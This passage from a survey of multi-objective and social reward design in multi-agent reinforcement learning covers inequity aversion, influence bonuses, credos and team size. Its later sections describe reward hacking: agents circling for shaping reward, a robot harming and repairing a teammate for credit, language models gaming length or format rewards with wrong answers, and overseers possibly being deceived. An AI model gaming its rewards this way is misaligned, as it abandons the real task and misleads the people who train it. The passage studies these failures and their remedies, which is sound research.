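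Guilt and envy change agents' incentives by making it less attractive to get ahead and more attractive to punish those who do. To test whether they also made learning easier, Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, and the benefit disappeared. A delayed penalty still reduces the total reward for selfish behaviour, so the original benefit must have come largely from the signal's timing as well as from the changed incentives. An agent that overharvests now and suffers for it hundreds of steps later has trouble connecting the two, and a prompt penalty makes the link easier to learn.

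Guilt resolved the Cleanup dilemma only when most agents had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. The method also requires every agent to observe the others' rewards.

### Rewards for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an added objective that does not depend on anyone else's reward. An agent k earns a bonus whenever its action changes what others are likely to do next:

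$$r^k = \alpha e^k + \beta c^k,\qquad c^k=\sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\,\big\|\,p(a^j\mid s^j)\,\big]$$

Here e is the reward from the game and c is the influence bonus. The bonus compares agent j's action probabilities after k's actual action with j's average probabilities over all the actions k might have taken. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. If j would turn left half the time on average but does so 90% of the time after k's move, k's bonus is 0.37. If j ignores k, the bonus is 0.

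In Cleanup and Harvest, agents with this bonus earned more in total than ordinary learners, and more than learners that could see the others' actions but got no bonus for influencing them. Jaques and colleagues also report totals above the inequity-averse groups' 275 and 750. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so a neighbour could tell from its movement that there was an apple beyond the neighbour's field of view.

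Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influencing an agent does not always help it. An agent could, for example, change a neighbour's plans by blocking its path. Their second experiment largely avoided this problem by letting agents send symbols to each other. The bonus trained only the choice of symbol, and each agent learned its movements from the game reward alone, so a listener could ignore messages that did not help it. Agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

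These groups again earned more for most of training than groups whose messages were trained on the game reward. Since the bonus did not directly reward any agent for cleaning the river or sparing an apple, the gain probably came from better information making learning easier. When the bonus applied to movements as well, it also changed the agents' objectives in the game, and the experiments do not separate this effect from that of better information.

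In a third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used its own predictions to calculate the bonus. These agents still outperformed agents that learned to make the same predictions but received no bonus, so the method can work without access to other agents' policies.

### Selfish, altruistic and mixed populations

In all the previous experiments, the designers chose how much their agents should care about others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether all agents should care equally. They borrowed social value orientation from psychology, which describes a person's preferred split between self and others as an angle. An agent's reward was

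$$U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}}-\theta_i\big|,\qquad \theta_i=\arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

where r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the others and θᵢ^SVO the angle that agent i prefers. A selfish agent prefers 0°, an agent that wants an equal split prefers 45°, and an altruist prefers 90°. The angle depends only on the ratio, so rewards of 1 for the agent and 2 for the others give the same angle, about 63°, as rewards of 5 and 10.

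Each population had 30 agents, and random groups of five played Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In mixed populations, the preferred angles varied around an average. The table gives the group's total reward and its equality:

| Population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
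| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruists) | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Altruists raised the total reward in both games but shared it very unequally. Some agents still had to eat the apples even when every agent preferred that others get the reward, so most learned to support a few that specialised in eating. A designer who considered only total reward in HarvestPatch would prefer the altruists, but one who cared about the worst-off agents would not.

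The total of 1,938.5 in Cleanup is the most striking result, at more than three times what the altruists earned. It is more convincing because McKee and colleagues had tuned the weight w on populations of altruists. They also report that the median agent did better in mixed populations, with 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

However, these results don't show that variety caused the improvement. The mixed population with an average of 75° differs from the altruists in both average and spread, and McKee and colleagues trained no population in which every agent preferred 75°. They trained both mixed and uniform populations only at an average of 45°. At that average, variety made little difference in Cleanup, where both kinds of population earned almost nothing, and the difference in HarvestPatch was smaller than the variation between mixed populations. A target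 of 75° may simply be better than 90°, since it leaves every agent some reason to eat.

The changed incentives affected behaviour. Within a mixed population, agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river and were more likely to clean while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch. McKee and colleagues argue that variety also helps learning, because agents that meet many kinds of partner can't rely on a fixed role. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) further examines the link between varied preferences and varied policies, including how agents cope with unfamiliar partners.

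### Weights that a designer can change later

All these methods combine the game reward and the social objective into one number before training, so a designer who later wants more cooperation has to retrain the agents. In *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, O'Callaghan and Mannion kept the objectives separate and gave each agent's network the objectives' current weights as an extra input. They took this approach from earlier work by Johan Källström and Fredrik Heintz.

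Their game was a simplified version of Wolfpack, in which two predators chase a prey around a 16 by 16 grid. Each predator received four rewards:

- −1 for every step;
- −1 for hitting a wall or an obstacle;
- 1 for capturing the prey with no other predator nearby;
- 1 for being nearby when the predators captured it together.

The weights on steps and walls stayed at 0.005 and 0.025. The remaining 0.97 was split between the two kinds of capture, in one of five proportions that each predator drew at random before every training episode. After 80,000 episodes, the designer could change a predator's behaviour by changing its weights. A higher weight on team captures made the predators approach each other first and then close in on the prey from different sides. Changing the weights also worked with values not used in training, and after O'Callaghan and Mannion added a third predator.

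The flexibility had a small cost. Agents trained for a single set of weights caught the prey slightly more often than tunable agents with the same weights. (An early test seemed to show the reverse, but only because two copies of the same network kept landing on the same square. Each copy then lost sight of the other and moved in step with it, so they never separated.)

The tunable weights were designed to change the agents' incentives, and the experiment did not test whether adding objectives improved performance on an original one. O'Callaghan and Mannion found that their version of Wolfpack was not a social dilemma, because cooperating gave a predator the higher capture rate whatever the other predator did. Their agents can switch between competition and cooperation, but the test does not show how well they would do so when cooperating lowers an agent's own reward.

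### Splitting a public good into two objectives

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, used a public goods game in which players either keep their coins or invest them in a fund that grows by a factor f. They split a player's payoff into its share of the fund, g^C, and the coins it kept, g^I. They call this step multi-objectivisation. The player then combines the two parts as

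$$u_i = \left(g_i^C\right)^{\beta_i} + g_i^I$$

With β = 1, this is just the original payoff, so the split makes no difference to a learner that recombines the parts in this way. The exponent changes the incentives. Orzan and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a taste for risk, since the return on an investment depends on other players, and a value below 1 as an aversion to it. Suppose two players have 4 coins each and f is 1.5:

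| β | Other invests: invest / keep | Other keeps: invest / keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 / 5.7 | 1.7 / 4 |
| 1 | 6 / 7 | 3 / 4 |
| 2 | 36 / 13 | 9 / 4 |

Keeping the coins is better in the original game, but with β = 2 investing is better whatever the other player does. This change depends on the units. If the players counted in tens of coins, the same four coins would be 0.4, and with β = 2 keeping them would again be better (0.49 against 0.36 when the other player invests).

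Orzan and colleagues trained 20 agents that played in groups of four, ten rounds at a time, with f between 0.5 and 6.5. With β = 0.5, agents learned to keep their coins in every kind of game, including those where investing was best for everyone. With β of 2 or more, they invested far more often than with β = 1. In populations where β varied a little around 1, agents no longer cooperated reliably even at f = 6.5, where investing gives each player more coins whatever the others do.

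The reported measure is how often agents cooperate, which is not always a good measure of welfare. When f is 0.5, a high β still makes agents more willing to invest, but if everyone invests 4 coins, everyone gets back only 2. The experiment shows that an exponent can change incentives in either direction, but the designer must still check the result against the original payoffs.

### Self, team and everyone

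The clearest evidence that a mixture of objectives can beat the designer's own goal comes from Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*. Each agent belongs to a team within a larger population and has a credo, a set of three weights that add up to 1:

$$R_i^{\text{cr}} = \psi_i\,IR_i + \phi_i\,TR_i + \omega_i\,SR_i$$

IR is the agent's own reward, TR is its team's average reward, and SR is the average reward of the whole population. All agents in a run had the same credo. If the designer wants the highest average reward for the population, a credo of (0, 0, 1) matches that goal exactly.

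Radke and colleagues began with a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 25 agents in five teams. At each step, every agent was paired with a partner and observed only the partner's team. An agent that cooperated lost c, and its partner gained 5. Agents rewarded only for their own payoff always defected. Agents rewarded only for the whole population's payoff always cooperated, and cooperation by all agents is the best possible result in this game.

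Agents that optimised only their team's reward cooperated more than their incentives would suggest. When c is 1, cooperating with a teammate raises the pair's average reward by (5 − 1)/2 = 2, while cooperating with a member of another team takes 1 from the agent's own team. Nearly all the agents still learned to cooperate with both. Single-round incentives don't explain the cooperation with other teams, so it came from the way the agents learned. Radke and colleagues suggest that team rewards vary less and that good experiences with teammates reinforce cooperation in general. The extra cooperation broke down in some settings where c was higher.

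In Cleanup, they trained six agents in three teams of two, with eight runs for each of 21 credos. Here is how much of an apple's value counts towards an agent's reward, depending on who eats it, and the average reward per agent:

| Credo (self, team, population) | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Another team's apple | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Lowest of all |
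| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |

Agents with a little self-interest earned 33% more than agents trained only on the population's reward, and agents trained mostly on their team's reward earned 30% more. Sharing only moves rewards between agents and leaves the average unchanged, so the added objectives do not inflate these figures.

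Radke and colleagues attribute the gain to the division of labour. The best arrangement they saw had two agents cleaning and four picking apples. In a typical run with the (0, 0, 1) credo, four agents cleaned and only two picked, collecting over 700 apples each. The cleaners received a full share of every apple, so they had little reason to try picking and remained stuck at a local optimum.

With a credo of (0.2, 0, 0.8), an apple gave a reward of 0.33 to the agent that ate it and 0.13 to every other agent. This led two more agents to pick apples. The four pickers collected about 600 apples each in a typical run, and the remaining two agents still received enough reward from the others' apples to keep cleaning.

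Teams reached the same division of labour in a different way. With a credo of (0.2, 0.8, 0), two of the three teams each had one member clean while the other picked. The cleaner got 40% of the value of its partner's apples and nothing from anyone else's, so its reward was clearly tied to one picker's. With more self-interest, at (0.4, 0.6, 0), only one team fully divided the work. Some of the other agents tried to rely on that team's cleaning, but the river was too dirty for enough apples to grow for them all.

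Mixed credos outperform selfish ones partly by changing incentives, since selfish agents have no reason to clean. The 30% gain over agents with the (0, 0, 1) credo must come from easier learning, because those agents already had the designer's goal, and perfect learners with that goal would have earned at least as much as any other group. This makes credo a strong example of multi-objectivisation, even though the helpful extra objective is partly selfish.

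Radke and colleagues picked the best credos after seeing all 21 results, so the reported gain may be somewhat too large, although four of the five best credos were similar, with a high weight on the team. They also calculated equality from rewards after sharing, which makes the (0, 0, 1) credo perfectly equal by definition. If equality is instead calculated from the apples each agent ate, it is 0.33 when two of the six agents pick all the apples in equal amounts, and 0.67 when four do. By that measure, the mixed credos would improve equality as well as the average reward.

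### How large should a team be?

If sharing with one partner can work better than sharing with everyone, there should be a best team size. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, use a small example to explain why. An agent can visit a switch, which earns nothing, or a reward site, which pays r only if somebody has visited the switch since the last payment. In a team of n that shares rewards equally, an agent visiting the switch earns r/n if a teammate is collecting the reward at that moment, so it learns more easily than an agent on its own that the switch is worth visiting.

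Larger teams make such coincidences more likely, but they also make it harder to tell what each agent contributed. Radke and colleagues prove that as a team grows, its average reward carries less information about its members' actions, approaching zero. Roughly, if the members' rewards vary independently, one agent's action changes the average by an amount proportional to 1/n, while the random variation in the average falls only as 1/√n. Going from 4 agents to 100 therefore makes an agent's effect five times smaller relative to the noise.

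They tested this in a version of the example with two extra, useless locations. A single agent earned 25.2% of its best possible reward, and a team of two earned 66.5% of its own. Larger teams brought diminishing returns and visited the reward site less often than they should have. A lone agent has no conflict of interest, so the improvement from one agent to two came from easier learning, though two agents could also each specialise instead of moving back and forth.

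In Cleanup with a single team, average reward was highest with two or four agents, half of them cleaning and half picking. With three agents, two cleaned and one picked. With six, three cleaned, but two of them repeatedly cleaned the same stretch of river. Crowding may explain some of the decline in reward in larger teams, since more agents shared an orchard of the same size. The overlapping cleaning routes and more random behaviour are better evidence than the lower reward that the agents had trouble learning separate roles.

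The pattern was similar in Neural MMO, a large simulated world where agents had to gather both food and water and earned a reward only when their scarcer supply increased. A lone agent never learned to collect both and earned nothing. Teams of two to four did best because their members shared supplies and learned to gather different resources.

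## How added objectives can produce worse behaviour

A well-known failure of an added reward comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received extra reward for heading towards the goal, so it learned to ride in circles and collect that reward on every lap.

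Suppose an agent riding a bicycle receives a bonus of 1 for each metre it moves towards a goal, with no penalty for moving away. A circular lap that takes it 5 metres closer and then 5 metres back earns 5, and the agent can repeat the lap indefinitely. With a penalty of 1 per metre for moving away, the lap would earn nothing. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that are not potential-based.

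### Paid to repair its own damage

Separate scores for help and harm allow a similar loop. The following case is an illustration, not a reported incident. A robot's reward counts each unit of help to a teammate a times and each unit of harm b times. The robot does d units of damage to a teammate and repairs it one step later, which earns

$$-b\,d+\gamma a\,d = d(\gamma a-b)$$

The trick increases the robot's return whenever γa > b. With damage of 3, a = 1.5, b = 1 and γ = 0.95, the gain is 3 × (1.425 − 1) = 1.275, although the teammate is no better off than before. Repeating the trick every two steps forever gives a return of about 13.1, so the robot would prefer it to finishing a job that gives a reward of 10 and ends the run.

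Weighting harm at least as heavily as help removes the incentive to repeat this loop, because discounting then makes every round a small loss. With a = b = 1, the robot loses 0.15. But the weights apply to the robot's estimates of help and harm. If it overestimates help by 50%, equal weights have the same effect as a = 1.5, and the loop again yields a net reward.

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) uses a reward with a similar imbalance. Its agents gather resources, make tools and fight monsters in a survival game, and earn 1 for each new achievement. To encourage competition, the researchers added a reward of 1 for attacking another agent and a penalty of 0.5 for being attacked. Two agents that hit each other once therefore gain 0.5 each, minus the penalty for any lost health. Agents trained with this reward completed fewer achievements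 than agents trained without it, though competition could have caused this even without the imbalance. The game's health reward, 0.1 times the change in an agent's health, is better balanced because losing a point and regaining it adds up to roughly zero.

### Penalties that stop all work

Raising b too far creates the opposite problem. If a delivery is worth 1 to the team and has a 2% chance of doing 3 units of harm, its expected score is 1 − 0.06b. Once b exceeds about 16.7, the robot scores highest by standing still, and the team loses deliveries worth 0.94 each after subtracting the expected harm.

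An agent that follows a strict rule, such as judging each action by its effect on whoever fares worst, is more likely to do nothing when its team is large. If an action has an independent 10% chance of harming each of 20 teammates, it has only a 12% chance of harming none of them. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas) makes the same point about an agent with dozens of objectives. Nearly every action will score badly on at least one objective, so the agent will usually do nothing.

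A heavy penalty also lets selfish agents take advantage, because a robot that never risks a collision has to give way to any robot that will. Selfish agents exploited one-sided altruists in the prisoner's dilemma in much the same way.

### Wrong measures and movable baselines

Designers often reward something that is easier to measure than welfare. Ye and colleagues gave agents a bonus for staying close to one another, since nearby agents can share tools and protect each other. The agents stayed together but earned less from the game itself. A poor measure can do much more damage, as in the proofs about search, where a misleading added objective made an otherwise manageable problem take exponential time.

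The baseline for measuring harm can also cause problems. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes two common baselines. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise baseline is the state that would follow if the agent did nothing only in the latest step.

With the inaction baseline, an agent can reduce its penalty by undoing its own work, which researchers call offsetting. For example, a robot rewarded for moving a crate out of a doorway might collect the reward and then put the crate back, because the crate would still be there if the robot had done nothing. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, because the crate would stay where it is if the robot now did nothing. But it also removes the incentive to close a door that the robot has just opened, even though the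 designer wants offsetting in that case.

An agent can also manipulate the stepwise baseline. For example, a robot could tilt a heavy shelf so that it stays up only while the robot holds it. A measure of immediate harm gives no penalty for this, because nobody is hurt yet. If doing nothing means letting go, the shelf would fall on a teammate and do 3 units of harm, so every further step of holding it counts as 3 units of help. Counting later harm as well would penalise the robot once for tilting the shelf but still reward it for every step of holding it.

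Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline for judging side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that, with this baseline, an agent escapes any penalty for side effects that would also have occurred if it had done nothing. A car may leave the road if its driver does nothing, so the paper suggests following the road as a better baseline, but this kind of baseline is hard to define for tasks in general. The paper also warns of interference, in which an agent prevents changes that it did not cause. In a warehouse, an agent might stop a teammate from emptying a shelf because the shelf was full at the start.

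### When the easier reward wins

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn reward, into two overlapping categories: flawed rewards, and environments with bugs and gaps that let the agent bypass the challenge. Recent experiments with language models show that adding together two individually reasonable rewards can also cause problems.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models to solve mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Short correct solutions exist, so the two rewards are compatible. The models nevertheless learned to write a bare guess of about nine tokens. In a second test, the extra reward was for a negative answer, which is right for only about 5% of the problems. In a third, models wrote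 programs and received extra reward if the program finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The table gives the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Model and extra reward | Before training | Correctness alone | Equal sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, short answer | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 |
| Smaller model, negative answer | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 |
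| Smaller model, instant program | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| Larger model, short answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Larger model, negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
| Larger model, instant program | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

These tests compare models trained with an added reward to models trained on the true objective alone, which is the comparison needed to evaluate multi-objectivisation. The models with the added reward did much worse in every test. The researchers chose rewards that were easy to exploit, so the results show how severe the problem can be, but not how often it occurs.

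Li and colleagues explain the failure with a small model of the choice between a shortcut and an honest attempt. In one example, the shortcut always earns the extra reward and is correct 10% of the time. An honest attempt is correct 91% of the time and earns the extra reward 10% of the time. The two rewards are worth the same, but the shortcut has the higher expected sum, 1.1 against 1.01, because the extra reward is more certain for the shortcut than correctness is for an honest attempt. They proved that, with idealised average updates, training on the sum then leads to the shortcut from any starting point.

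Giving the extra reward a small weight does not always solve the problem. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest attempt in this example scores 0.83 and the shortcut 0.19. But the models learned with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and divides each answer's lead over the average by the spread of the rewards. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and four are short, a weight of 0.1 gives the short answers a reward of 0.1 and the others 0. The average and the spread are both 0.05, so the short answers get +1 and the others −1, exactly as they would with a weight of 0.5. In the test with negative answers, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually ruined the smaller model, while a weight of 0.1 was safe for the larger one.

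The same pattern appeared in a search agent that Verma trained with a sum of five rewards (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Verma classes the result as reward hacking, and also mentions a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. However, removing the added rewards is not always the solution. Verma reports that an agent trained only on a score for its answers collapsed while one trained with several rewards did not, and that agents without rewards for good behaviour made far too many tool calls.

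All these models were single agents. In a team, credit assignment makes the true reward even harder to learn from, so an easy individual bonus has a greater advantage over it.

### Weights that suit only one stage

A weight that suits a skilled agent can stop a beginner from learning. Suppose a beginner robot does 3 units of harm on 40% of its deliveries, while a skilled one does the same harm on only 2%. With b = 1, a delivery is worth −0.2 on average to the beginner and 0.94 to the skilled robot, so the beginner may learn to stand still and never become skilled. Similarly, the robots whose early training favoured saving effort learned to do nothing.

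*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly accuracy can fall when several rewards are combined with fixed weights. A language model received equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length on mathematics problems. Between training steps 35 and 40, its total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while its accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Most of its answers were then short, correctly formatted and wrong, so it had few correct ones to learn from.

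Their remedy changes the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if it is lower than the others, unstable or no longer improving. The part of the rule that responds to low rewards is

$$S_i=\ln\!\left(1+e^{k(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\right)$$

where μᵢ is the recent average of reward i, μ̄ is the average across all the rewards, and k sets how strongly the rule reacts. If accuracy averages 0.1, format and length average 1, and k is 5, then this part alone gives accuracy a weight of 2.65 and the other two 0.175 each. A tidy, short, wrong answer now earns 0.35 instead of 2.

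On three sets of test problems, the model's average accuracy was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed reward weights and 60.7% with changing ones. A second model improved even with fixed weights, from 8.5% to 15.9%, and reached 18.6% with changing ones. The main results include no model trained on accuracy alone, so they do not show that the format and length rewards were worth adding.

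The rule is also based on the assumption that a low reward should get more weight. In the test that rewarded negative answers, the untrained models gave such answers less than 1% of the time, so a rule of this kind would begin by raising the weight on the reward that caused the harm. Yuan and colleagues allow a designer to set preferred weights in advance, but the designer would have to know which reward to distrust.

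### Making every gain reversible

The potential-based form removes the bicycle's incentive to circle, and it also removes the incentive to harm a teammate and then repair it. Suppose the potential is 0 while the teammate is unharmed and −3 while it is damaged. With γ = 0.95, doing the damage earns 0.95 × (−3) − 0 = −2.85. Repairing it earns 0 − (−3) = 3, which is worth 2.85 when discounted by one step, so the total is 0.

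Leaving the damage unrepaired also comes to 0. The robot loses 2.85 when it does the damage, then earns 0.95 × (−3) + 3 = 0.15 on every later step, which adds up to 2.85 over an endless run with discounting. As in the prisoner's dilemma, this kind of shaping can't make a selfish agent care about others.

If the aim is to change the agent's objective, the designer can reward the teammate's welfare instead of changes in it. If damage makes the teammate earn 3 less per step, the robot's reward then falls by 3 times the designer's chosen weight for each step the damage lasts. With a weight of 1 and γ = 0.95, damage repaired after one step lowers the robot's return by 3, while permanent damage lowers it by 60. The robot therefore no longer gains from repeatedly damaging and repairing its teammate, but still has an incentive to avoid harming it. Errors in measuring welfare remain.

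### Limits on harm and loss aversion

Another remedy is to have the agent first keep harm below a threshold and then do as well as it can on its task. This rules out serious damage however large the reward for it, but harm below the threshold goes unpenalised. If the agent still earns credit for help, damage of 1 followed by repair now earns 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425, compared with 0.425 when harm had a weight of 1. Limiting the total harm over a whole run would at least restrict how often the agent could do this. A threshold of zero may rule out any action that carries a risk of harm.

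Smith and colleagues wanted to avoid this sudden change at the threshold. They pass each objective's value x through a function that shrinks gains and magnifies losses, then add up the results:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & \text{if } x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An action that gives the team 5 and takes 1 from one teammate scores 1.79 − 1.72 = 0.07, so the agent narrowly accepts it. If the teammate loses 2 instead, the action scores 1.79 − 6.39 = −4.6 and the agent refuses it, although a plain sum would still give +3.

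With this rule, an agent also gains nothing by causing harm and then repairing it when help and harm are on the same scale, because the function never enlarges a gain or shrinks a loss. If the agent overvalues help by half, it gains from doing this only when the damage is below about 0.3. This is a clear improvement over a weighted sum, where the gain grows with the damage.

The researchers compared their function with the best threshold rule from earlier work in four small grid worlds. In each, an agent had a task reward and a penalty for side effects, such as dropping bottles or leaving doors open. They also multiplied one of the two rewards by different factors. The table gives average scores during training, with the loss-averse rule first and the threshold rule second:

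| Task | Original rewards | Task reward × 100 | Penalty × 100 | Penalty × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57 / 2.55 | 5.38 / 2.04 | −4.33 / −0.21 | 0.03 / 1.67 |
| Doors | 4.31 / 4.51 | 4.94 / 4.01 | 2.98 / 2.06 | −0.93 / −0.79 |
| Pushing a box | 11.06 / 10.91 | 10.86 / 9.90 | 2.97 / 10.67 | −15.22 / −14.76 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44 / 26.40 | 27.11 / 27.41 | 16.39 / 17.02 | 28.93 / 28.76 |

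The loss-averse rule did clearly better with breakable bottles, which are lost for good when dropped, and about as well as the other rule elsewhere. The two rules performed almost the same after training, so the advantage comes from making fewer mistakes while learning. The loss-averse rule still performed well when the task reward changed, but not when the penalty changed.

The function itself depends on the units. If a designer measures the gain of 5 and the loss of 2 in units ten times larger, they become 0.5 and 0.2. The score is then 0.41 − 0.22 = +0.19, and the agent accepts an action it would otherwise refuse. Changing the scale therefore changes the agent's goal, whereas badly scaled hints in the pursuit task slowed learning without changing the best policy.

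A loss-averse agent can still become paralysed when every action harms someone. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help if its rule blocks an action that a plain sum would have chosen and it has no other usable plan. They have not tested this, and a team that must act many times a second couldn't wait for an answer.

### Credit only when the task succeeds

Li and colleagues instead give the extra reward only when the answer is correct. In the simplest version, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct answer scores 1. With this rule, the smaller model solved 45.3% of the problems and the larger one 58.1%, compared with 48.1% and 63.4% when trained on correctness alone, but their answers were 33% and 44% shorter. In the tests with negative answers and instant programs, accuracy stayed close to the level reached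 by training on correctness alone.

Giving some credit to long correct answers is important, because models went back to bare guesses when they were rewarded only for answers that were both short and correct.

This is a good way to add a secondary preference to a task that the agent can already do sometimes, but it is no use as a hint for a task that the agent never completes. The chefs who had never delivered a soup would have earned nothing for putting onions in the pot. The designer must also know which reward comes first. Li and colleagues can pick the first reward automatically by training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model least, but they acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee agreement with what people want.

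### Keeping the signals separate

A failure is easier to notice when people can see each reward separately. Yuan and colleagues could tell that accuracy was falling because they plotted it apart from the total, and Verma advises checking the individual rewards first when reward rises but test results fall. In the harm-and-repair loop, the net score stays near zero while the separate totals for help and harm keep climbing, so scoring them separately reveals the loop even though it also makes the loop possible. Separate scores would not expose the robot holding the shelf, because its record shows plenty of help and no harm.

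Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, propose keeping objectives separate throughout an AI system's use. The system learns a set of policies for different trade-offs, people or the system select one, and an overseer reviews what happens. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer can switch to another policy without retraining. If an objective was missing, the designers have to add it and train again. Separate values can also show when a system faces an unfamiliar trade-off. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could shut down or, if there is time, ask a person.

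A system that keeps its signals separate still needs a rule for combining them before it can act. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a speed bump, with scores for speed, cost and comfort. Braking scores (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating scores (5, −0.2, −1). If a passenger with a bad back weights the three at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, braking totals 1 and accelerating totals 0, so the car brakes. If another passenger weights them at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the totals are 0.26 and 2.76, so the car accelerates. Keeping the scores separate does not determine which passenger's weights the car should use, or what to do when both are in it.

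Vamplew and colleagues accept that agents need such a rule. They argue for separate signals because people can then see the rule and change it, while with a single reward, the rule is hidden in the training. This is an advantage only if somebody checks the results and has the authority to change the weights. They also concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand.

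Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that writing a combining rule for everyone affected is likely to be very difficult. A rule based on average preferences may neglect minorities, and putting each choice to a vote takes time. Most existing methods are also efficient only for small numbers of objectives, and most research considers two to four. In a team of ten, an agent that kept separate help and harm scores for each of its nine teammates would have 18 objectives.
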